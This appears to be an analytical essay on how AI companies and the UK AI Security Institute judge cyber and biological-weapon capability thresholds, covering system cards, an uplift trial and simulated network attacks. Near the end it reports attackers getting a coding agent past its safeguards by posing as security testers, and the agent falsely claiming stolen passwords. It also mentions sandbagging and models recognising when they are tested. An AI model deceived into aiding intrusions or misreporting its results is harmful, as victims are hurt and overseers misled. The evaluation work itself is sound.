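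The number of attackers matters too. If a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% for 10,000 beginners who try once each, it adds 20 successful attacks, although it has barely helped any individual. The Forum leaves open how to weigh this cumulative help against help that enables one attacker to carry out an enormous attack.

Koessler and colleagues' argument for fixing limits in advance applies here too, because a company that defines "significant" only after seeing the results can easily decide, even sincerely, that its new model falls just short. Outsiders cannot check the decision unless they know how much weight the company gave each test.

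Judgment is hard to avoid when a model passes some tests and fails others, but a company can limit its discretion. It could name in advance some results that would each be enough to cross the threshold, such as an unaided attack on a particular kind of hardened system. The company could not then explain away any of these results. If the model produced none of them, the company would still have to weigh the rest of the evidence before concluding that the model was below the threshold.

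### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's definition of Critical comes close to such a list, because it describes two capabilities, and either is enough to meet it. In its announcement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI explained Astra's rating by paraphrasing the first, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. It did not say separately whether Astra met the second, which involves new kinds of attack planned from a general goal.

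OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the two long tests that gave the most direct evidence. In the first, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra did so in another 12 hours.

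In the second test, Astra found and exploited an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. It could then turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

OpenAI also used several benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and breaks each attack into 16 milestones. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success for full marks, so it can get a perfect score without being perfectly reliable. A model with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would score 100% about two times in three. The newer version, with 20 recently disclosed flaws, is better evidence that Astra was not relying on memory. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

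| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how software behaves without its source code (SRE-Bench, best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of software like that in OpenAI's own systems (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and devices (Irregular's FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios (Irregular's CyScenarioBench, average success) | 27% | 59% |

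The outside testers were more cautious about hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software and a modern mobile device, and concludes that it could pose meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also attacked a browser, but the testers had switched off the protection that confines web content, so the attack would have been incomplete under ordinary settings.

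This need not contradict OpenAI's findings, because the two evaluations used different targets and companies do not share a definition of "hardened". Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but a model able to solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all seven about 21% of the time.

The evidence fits some parts of the definition better than others. It clearly shows that Astra could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. There is also good evidence that it did so without human intervention, although in the browser test the experts noticed the missing protections and set the new task. OpenAI did not sort its results by the severity of the flaws. The most doubtful part is "many", since the two main tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's findings add other systems, but no fully hardened ones.

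Much of the difference between High and Critical depends on these words. Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could already exploit serious unknown flaws in several real systems, but OpenAI kept it below Critical because the model never completed an attack on a hardened target by itself. Astra went further by completing an attack on the browser. Still, a company that read "many" more strictly could have waited for more evidence.

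On 7 August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold because it greatly reduces the harm a wrong rating could do. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so waiting for proof would have left Astra without them for several weeks.

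### Whether the reasoning went step by step

OpenAI presented the benchmarks and the two expert-led tests, then introduced its conclusion with the words "All together". It did not reach the rating by working through a kill chain, which would have meant listing the stages of an attack, scoring Astra on each and combining the scores.

The first condition in the definition covers only two steps, finding a flaw and exploiting it, and Astra did both in a single run, so assessing this condition hardly required a chain. When a model has done what the definition describes, nobody has to estimate its chance of success from separate steps. Sandbagging is also less of a worry, because it is hard to fake a working attack that experts have checked.

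However, there are more steps between exploiting a flaw and causing serious harm. OpenAI's policy reserves the Critical level for abilities that carry a real risk of opening an unprecedented route to severe harm. Skilled people already find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers, so the new element is a machine doing it alone, perhaps many times over. OpenAI showed that Astra could do this but did not estimate how much more harm would follow. The rating is therefore good evidence that Astra has the ability, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

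OpenAI did break attacks into steps when it designed the safeguards. The Astra system card names three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, develop reliable exploits, link the steps together and keep an intrusion going. It also considered attackers who spread harmless-looking requests over several sessions or accounts and assemble the answers themselves. These questions resemble Google DeepMind's questions about costs, but OpenAI published no estimates for the individual steps.

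Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November decision to give the same cyber rating to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests that informed the cyber rating in their own section, separate from additional tests included for information. This makes the basis for the rating easier to identify, though a list of relevant tests doesn't specify how to combine their results.

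According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. This would matter a great deal for a model that appeared to fall just short of the top level, but it matters less for one that has already reached it.

### What the EU code and SB 53 require

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 give companies considerable freedom in setting thresholds. In the extracts that METR quotes, the code lets a company supplement its capability tiers with estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave, and SB 53 lets a developer choose between a single threshold and several tiers. Neither provision mentions the steps of an attack, and both would allow a company to rely on one test of a complete attack. According to METR, companies usually base their thresholds on threat models, meaning plausible pathways to catastrophe.

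The code requires measurable tiers, and a threshold such as "significant" help is hard to measure. A company could make it measurable by specifying the test, the comparison group and the size of the improvement that counts. The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model had reached its top level, as Astra did, would have to define a higher one.

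Under SB 53, a developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. This gives the wording legal weight, but it may encourage vagueness. If a company promises safeguards for any model that completes a specified attack, a regulator can check whether it kept the promise, but if the promise covers models that give attackers "significant" help, the regulator must first show that the help was significant.

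## Biological weapons thresholds and the dispute over laboratory skill

OpenAI could let Astra attack a browser to show that it was able to. Developers cannot test a biological weapons threshold that directly, so they use substitutes such as written questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. How much concern a high score warrants depends on what currently stops people from making such weapons. The usual explanation has been that beginners lack practical laboratory skill, which a chatbot may or may not be able to teach.

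### How developers divide the work

Developers publish only broad labels for the stages of a biological attack. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. For new weapons, the company lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination. These labels are much less detailed than the 17 steps of the DHS event tree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company studies whether a model can help someone through long processes that require knowledge and skill, often fail, and have many bottlenecks. Research and development adds further bottlenecks for new weapons.

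Companies have good reason to publish little about the obstacles an attacker would face, because a detailed list could help one. But without that detail, outsiders can't check whether a tested step is one every attacker has to complete.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) uses laboratory skill as its example of a bottleneck. It also describes a more direct test, in which beginners attempt a harmless version of the main sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. With this test, the developer doesn't have to assume which step is the bottleneck.

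### Can AI teach laboratory skill?

Much of what laboratory workers know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by watching and doing and never fully wrote it down. In the same way, a beginner can't learn from a recipe how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. AI models learn largely from written material, so people who think the barrier is high expect a model to be much better at explaining a procedure than at getting a beginner through it.

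Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, citing Ho and Berg (2025), that current biology benchmarks leave out hands-on skill and the practical difficulties of laboratory work. The benchmarks mostly measure factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer, and experts write the questions in technical language. An expert may notice a model's wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may follow it.

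Other researchers, including Sandbrink in 2023, have warned that AI could help beginners acquire dangerous skills by assisting them interactively. A model can answer follow-up questions at any hour and suggest changes based on a photograph of a failed attempt, which is part of what a mentor does. On this view, a lack of tacit knowledge slows beginners down, but they can overcome it with practice and coaching.

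Neither side had much direct evidence. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies with human participants had tested only planning or searching for information. The few that took place in a laboratory were short or had no more than ten participants.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran a much larger trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

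Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that represented the main laboratory work of producing a virus. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

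| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the first core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the first core task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the internet group was ahead by one person. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. When the researchers counted everyone, none of the differences in the later four tasks was statistically significant, though the difference on the first core task came close. Among regular attenders, the difference on that task was significant, but the researchers made many comparisons, so one could easily have been significant by chance. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

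Beginners with AI tended to get further even when they didn't finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical analysis put the probability that AI helped people progress between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

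The estimate is so uncertain largely because few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while a panel of specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the chance from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the chance to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect roughly one time in four.

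AI could therefore have had an effect even though the trial found no significant difference. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as a rise from 7% to 40%, but it does little to rule out a doubling.

### Where the beginners got stuck

The results for individual tasks don't fully support either view of laboratory skill. Experts had expected the first core task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge usually learned from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group completed it without a mentor or AI. It was also the task in which AI seemed to help most. Both findings support the view that the barrier is overstated.

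The next core task required participants to analyse technical information and choose the right materials. The AI models often gave wrong answers on this task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often. A lack of reliable information, which a better model could supply, held participants back, at least in part. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology already make far fewer such mistakes.

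Other findings support the view that the barrier is high. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a movement that text only describes. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the AI group became less convinced. Participants who used AI more did no better at the first core task. Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have known how to use the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

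A gain at one task also does little to raise overall completion while later tasks remain hard. In the trial, the AI group was about 25% more likely to complete the first core task. If the extra people who completed it had then done as well as the internet group at the other two tasks, overall completion would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, which is one more person in a group of 77.

The 1.42 gain is for a hypothetical task of the same general kind, and the gains in the real tasks were uneven, so multiplying 1.42 across steps would be a mistake. Three steps would give 1.42³ ≈ 2.9, but Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 for the three core tasks.

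### What the trial can show about a bottleneck

In the trial, about 95% of the beginners who had the best chatbots of mid-2025 failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. This result does not establish that a lack of laboratory skill was the reason, because lack of time, wrong information and poor use of the models may all have contributed. Participants also chose which tasks to work on and could start some only after finishing others, so a low success rate on a late task partly reflects earlier failures.

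The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a single project. It was also harder in that participants could not ask other people for help or study between sessions. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

The participants were a reasonable match for thresholds about people with basic scientific training, but a poor match for trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much AI helps experts.

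The trial's date is a larger problem. The newest models in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the final weeks, and developers had released several stronger generations by December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They published six months after the last session, while some of Anthropic's releases in 2026 were only a few weeks apart. A trial of this kind can correct assumptions about where beginners get stuck, but it takes too long to inform a decision about releasing a particular model.

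The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and its members would benefit from a finding that AI gives little help. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. Registering the main measure in advance and hiding the group assignments also left little room for anyone to influence the result.

Anthropic had already tested one of the models that participants used, Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), these tests included trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold then in force, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards required at that level. Hong and colleagues could not rule out a substantial effect either, so their results don't show that these safeguards were excessive.

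### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers known weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

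Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". With such a model, a well-resourced team could complete the whole project without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to this threshold among recent changes to the company's policy.

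The dispute about laboratory skill matters mainly for CB-1. A well-resourced team can hire people who already have laboratory skills, so CB-2 depends much more on whether a model can supply original ideas and good scientific judgment.

Anthropic treats its leading models as if they had reached CB-1. It no longer tries to settle whether they have, which it says is difficult to determine with full confidence. For Mythos 5.1, the resulting protections include filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, limits on who can have exemptions, and security against model theft. Anthropic judges the remaining catastrophic risk to be low but "still not negligible".

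The summary at the front of the same document is firmer, saying that the company judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. Someone who read only the summary could mistake a precaution for a finding. The precaution is reasonable because a conclusive trial would take a long time and an underestimate could do great harm. It also lets Anthropic strengthen its safeguards without first resolving the dispute about tacit knowledge.

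### The tests behind the judgments

Some of Anthropic's tests for CB-1 are automated. On two long virology tasks, the company considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong scores on the same test, yet beginners using those models did not complete significantly more of the work. A score well above the experts' average is therefore not enough to show that a model can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The test may still measure useful knowledge, and a large enough trial might have found a benefit.

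Anthropic itself has doubts about whether another of its automated tests, a design exercise it plans to drop, measures the step that matters. It is increasingly concerned that the results don't indicate whether a design would work in reality, because the automatic grader may reject some sound answers and accept some that would fail.

For CB-2, two further automated tests compare the model with human specialists or with existing scientific software. Anthropic also relies heavily on experts, who worked through scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median score was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist,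 but the third gave it 0.

With a panel this small, differences between reviewers can greatly affect the results. The chemist who gave a 0 may have found a real weakness or may have used the model badly, and three scores are too few to tell which.

In another exercise, run with the company Frontier Design Group, five biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. The two pairs with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher than the three without. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

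This comes close to what CB-2 describes, since people with a model nearly matched people with rarer knowledge. But there were only five teams, and the specialists were not necessarily among the best in the world. The exercise also took place entirely on paper, so it is better evidence about planning than about carrying out a plan.

Anthropic combined these results by judgment, without a published formula. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's tests, says that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 mainly because of four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor awareness of its own technical limits, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Anthropic said it held this conclusion "with some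 uncertainty".

In effect, Anthropic treated these abilities as children of an AND node, so strength in literature research could not make up for a lack of judgment. That makes sense if a leading specialist's value comes from having them all at once. The fourth weakness is less reassuring than the others because, although the mistakes might ruin a beginner's project, a well-resourced team could include scientists who are good enough to catch them without being world leaders.

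### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) says the company treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless gave the model the expanded biological safeguards already applied to other leading models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release.

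In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a larger planning exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions made with it, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

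Still, none of the plans scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best overall came from a team of specialists. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant research or overestimating how new a small variation was. It concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

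The estimated speedup rose from about four times with one model to more than seven with the next, assuming both sets of teams had 16 hours, or two working days. Google DeepMind's method would register a change like that because it looks for reductions in the resources an attack requires. A threshold based on whether a model can replace a leading specialist may not, because the plans can remain impractical even when teams produce them faster. Which measure is more useful depends on whether experts can easily fix the plans' flaws, which the feasibility scores don't show.

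### Whether the tests would catch a sudden change

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but he objects to how Anthropic decides. In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and then relies on its overall impression. He wants Anthropic to say what higher numbers would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Without that information, an outsider can see that a model has improved but not how close it is to the threshold.

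He also expects that some future model will turn out to have been a step change, because someone will find a way to overcome the models' typical failures. He writes of Anthropic's tests, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

A bottleneck could produce such a jump. While poor judgment holds a team back, a model that gets better at research and calculation barely raises the team's chance of success, and testers will report a modest improvement. If the team then overcomes that weakness, its chance of success could rise sharply.

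The last improvement could come without a new model. Users might learn to catch a released model's mistakes, and a test before its release would not have measured that skill. Participants in the planning exercise for Mythos 5.2 also reported significant problems with the products and tools they used, and some of these problems were unrelated to the model's abilities. Better software might fix them without any change to the model.

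Anthropic could reduce the danger by repeating the human tests after release, with people who have had months of practice. It could also name in advance a result that would count as reaching CB-2, such as a feasibility score of 7 out of 10 from a team without a specialist.

Strong safeguards on a model judged to be below CB-2 limit the harm if a warning comes late, but they don't cover every user equally. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are more permissive. If Anthropic has misjudged the model, it has to rely more on its checks on those organisations to prevent misuse.

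## UK government tests of whole cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons, because researchers can build a network with nothing valuable on it and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the 2024 inability template under its earlier name, does this in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model completed one of AISI's ranges for the first time. By December, two models had completed the hardest range AISI had built.

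### Why the institute tests whole attacks

AISI first tested separate skills. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how it adapted public capture-the-flag exercises and then began building its own ranges. The capture-the-flag exercises were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders who monitor a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that even expert-level exercises test each skill in isolation. A real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and takes skilled people hours, days or weeks.

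In a range, testers watch the model attempt a whole attack, so they don't need a rule for combining results from separate steps. SaferAI had to multiply estimates for each step, and Google's specialists had to weigh a high score on single skills against a zero on simulated attacks. Testers using a range also don't have to assume that the steps are independent or that the model gets only one try at each. If the model wastes hours on a dead end, or finds something early that makes a later step easy, the result reflects it. However, the result applies to one network, and another might be much easier or harder.

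### Three ranges

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Both networks contain deliberate weaknesses, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends either network, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

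The third range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices. Its builders did not deliberately include an attack route, so they did not know whether one existed.

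| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
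| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Before April, the best model on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to reach the end. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a model can improve noticeably between versions without a new release. A developer that tests an early version against its threshold may therefore release a more capable model than the one it tested.

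In July, AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts, and Moonshot later published the model for anyone to download, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An attacker facing an undefended network can try again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

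### Whether single skills predicted the results

On AISI's expert-level exercises, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. If every step of The Last Ones had been that hard, and the model had only one try at each, its chance of finishing would have been

0.73³² ≈ 0.00004,

or about once in 24,000 attempts. It finished three times in ten. Most of the steps were presumably easier than an expert exercise, and the model could try again when something failed. Multiplying its exercise scores would therefore have made the model look harmless. In Google's tests, single skills had misled in the other direction, making Gemini 3 Pro look better at whole attacks than it was.

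Models with similar scores on single skills can also perform differently on a range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 on single exercises at all four levels of difficulty, but averaged 11 steps to Opus 4.6's 16 on the range The Last Ones. AISI regards the range result as weaker evidence than the exercise scores because it has far fewer ranges than exercises.

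Conversely, Kimi K3 failed at a single skill but completed an attack. In the joint evaluation, it did not develop a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models succeeded in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Yet Kimi K3 took over the simulated company once without help. Attacking a network with deliberate weaknesses evidently didn't require the skill that those 41 tasks measured. If an inability argument had treated exploit development as a required step, evaluators would have cleared a model that could attack a small, vulnerable network by itself.

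The exercises also became too easy before the ranges did. AISI uses them to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure their limits accurately. Of the six exercises that would take a person at least eight hours, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI had limited how much computing they could use. These results alone gave little reason to expect both models to fail The Last Ones as often as they did.

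Tests of single skills did predict which OpenAI model would do better on Zero Energy. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of its easy challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with Sol's 15% and 17%. These improvements are large, but no one could have predicted from them that the number of completed attacks on Zero Energy would go from none to all.

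Long chains can produce such a jump. If an attack has 20 required steps and a model's chance of eventually getting through each one rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 1% to 82%. A threshold based on single skills would have to be between 80% and 99%, and the right value would depend on the number of steps and how often the model can retry.

### Where the models stalled

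The point at which models got stuck on The Last Ones clearly moved closer to the end. GLM-5.2 closely matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. Opus 4.6 averaged five more steps, and some later models reached the end.

The average for Mythos Preview is less informative than it looks because it includes three complete runs. Those three account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed in ten attempts. The other seven attempts therefore averaged

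(220 − 96) ÷ 7 ≈ 17.7 steps,

only a little more than Opus 4.6's average. Kimi K3's nine unsuccessful attempts averaged about 15. One possible explanation is a difficult stretch near the middle of the range, with models that get past it usually going on to finish. But attempts that failed at many different points could produce the same averages. If there was a difficult stretch, the leading American models had mostly overcome it by July. With an average of 28.5 steps, fewer than a quarter of their attempts can have ended by step 17.

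A stall is also hard to interpret. AISI points out that the model may lack the technical skill for a particular step, or may be unable to keep planning and working for that long. A developer would need to know which, because only an expert could supply the missing skill, while a person with no technical skill could keep the model organised. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so its failure showed almost nothing about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

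Some models may simply have run out of budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones (a token is a word or part of one), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that such limits affect both a model's score and how fast AI seems to be improving. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a serious attacker could afford a much larger budget.

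### The hardened network

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to last, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed the result.

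GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. Newspapers focused on its best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the test, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, building a test and passing it are different tasks. The useful comparison would be with human attackers on the same network. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

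A model that succeeded 78% of the time would achieve twelve successes in twelve attempts about once in 20 such tests, so this result does not prove perfect reliability. It is still much better than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on an easier network seven months earlier.

AISI was most struck by the models' methods. As well as using known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This matters for any threshold based on a catalogue of past attacks, which will not contain what a model invents. AISI sees the result as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the part about planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI had not separately said that GPT-6 Astra met that part.

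The models' task was easier because the network had no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that would normally limit help with hacking, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), repeats this warning in its abstract. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of cybersecurity help.

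AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower start after the break-in by design. None of the three ranges therefore tested a whole attack in Malone's sense. They covered most of his second chain, the movement inside the network, and little or nothing of the first, which gets the attacker through the perimeter. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold, so that AISI can measure the two parts separately.

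This gap matters a great deal for a threshold about a model carrying out a complete attack alone. It matters less for a threshold about a model helping human attackers, because they may be able to get in some other way, as the thieves who robbed Target did with a contractor's stolen login.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

The institute's ranges test what a model can do alone, but attackers can work with a model and direct it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. They had got Claude to help by telling it that the work was legitimate testing for a security company.

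Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, for example to decide whether to move from research to an actual intrusion, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, as long as supervising the AI doesn't use up the time saved.

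Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic described this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

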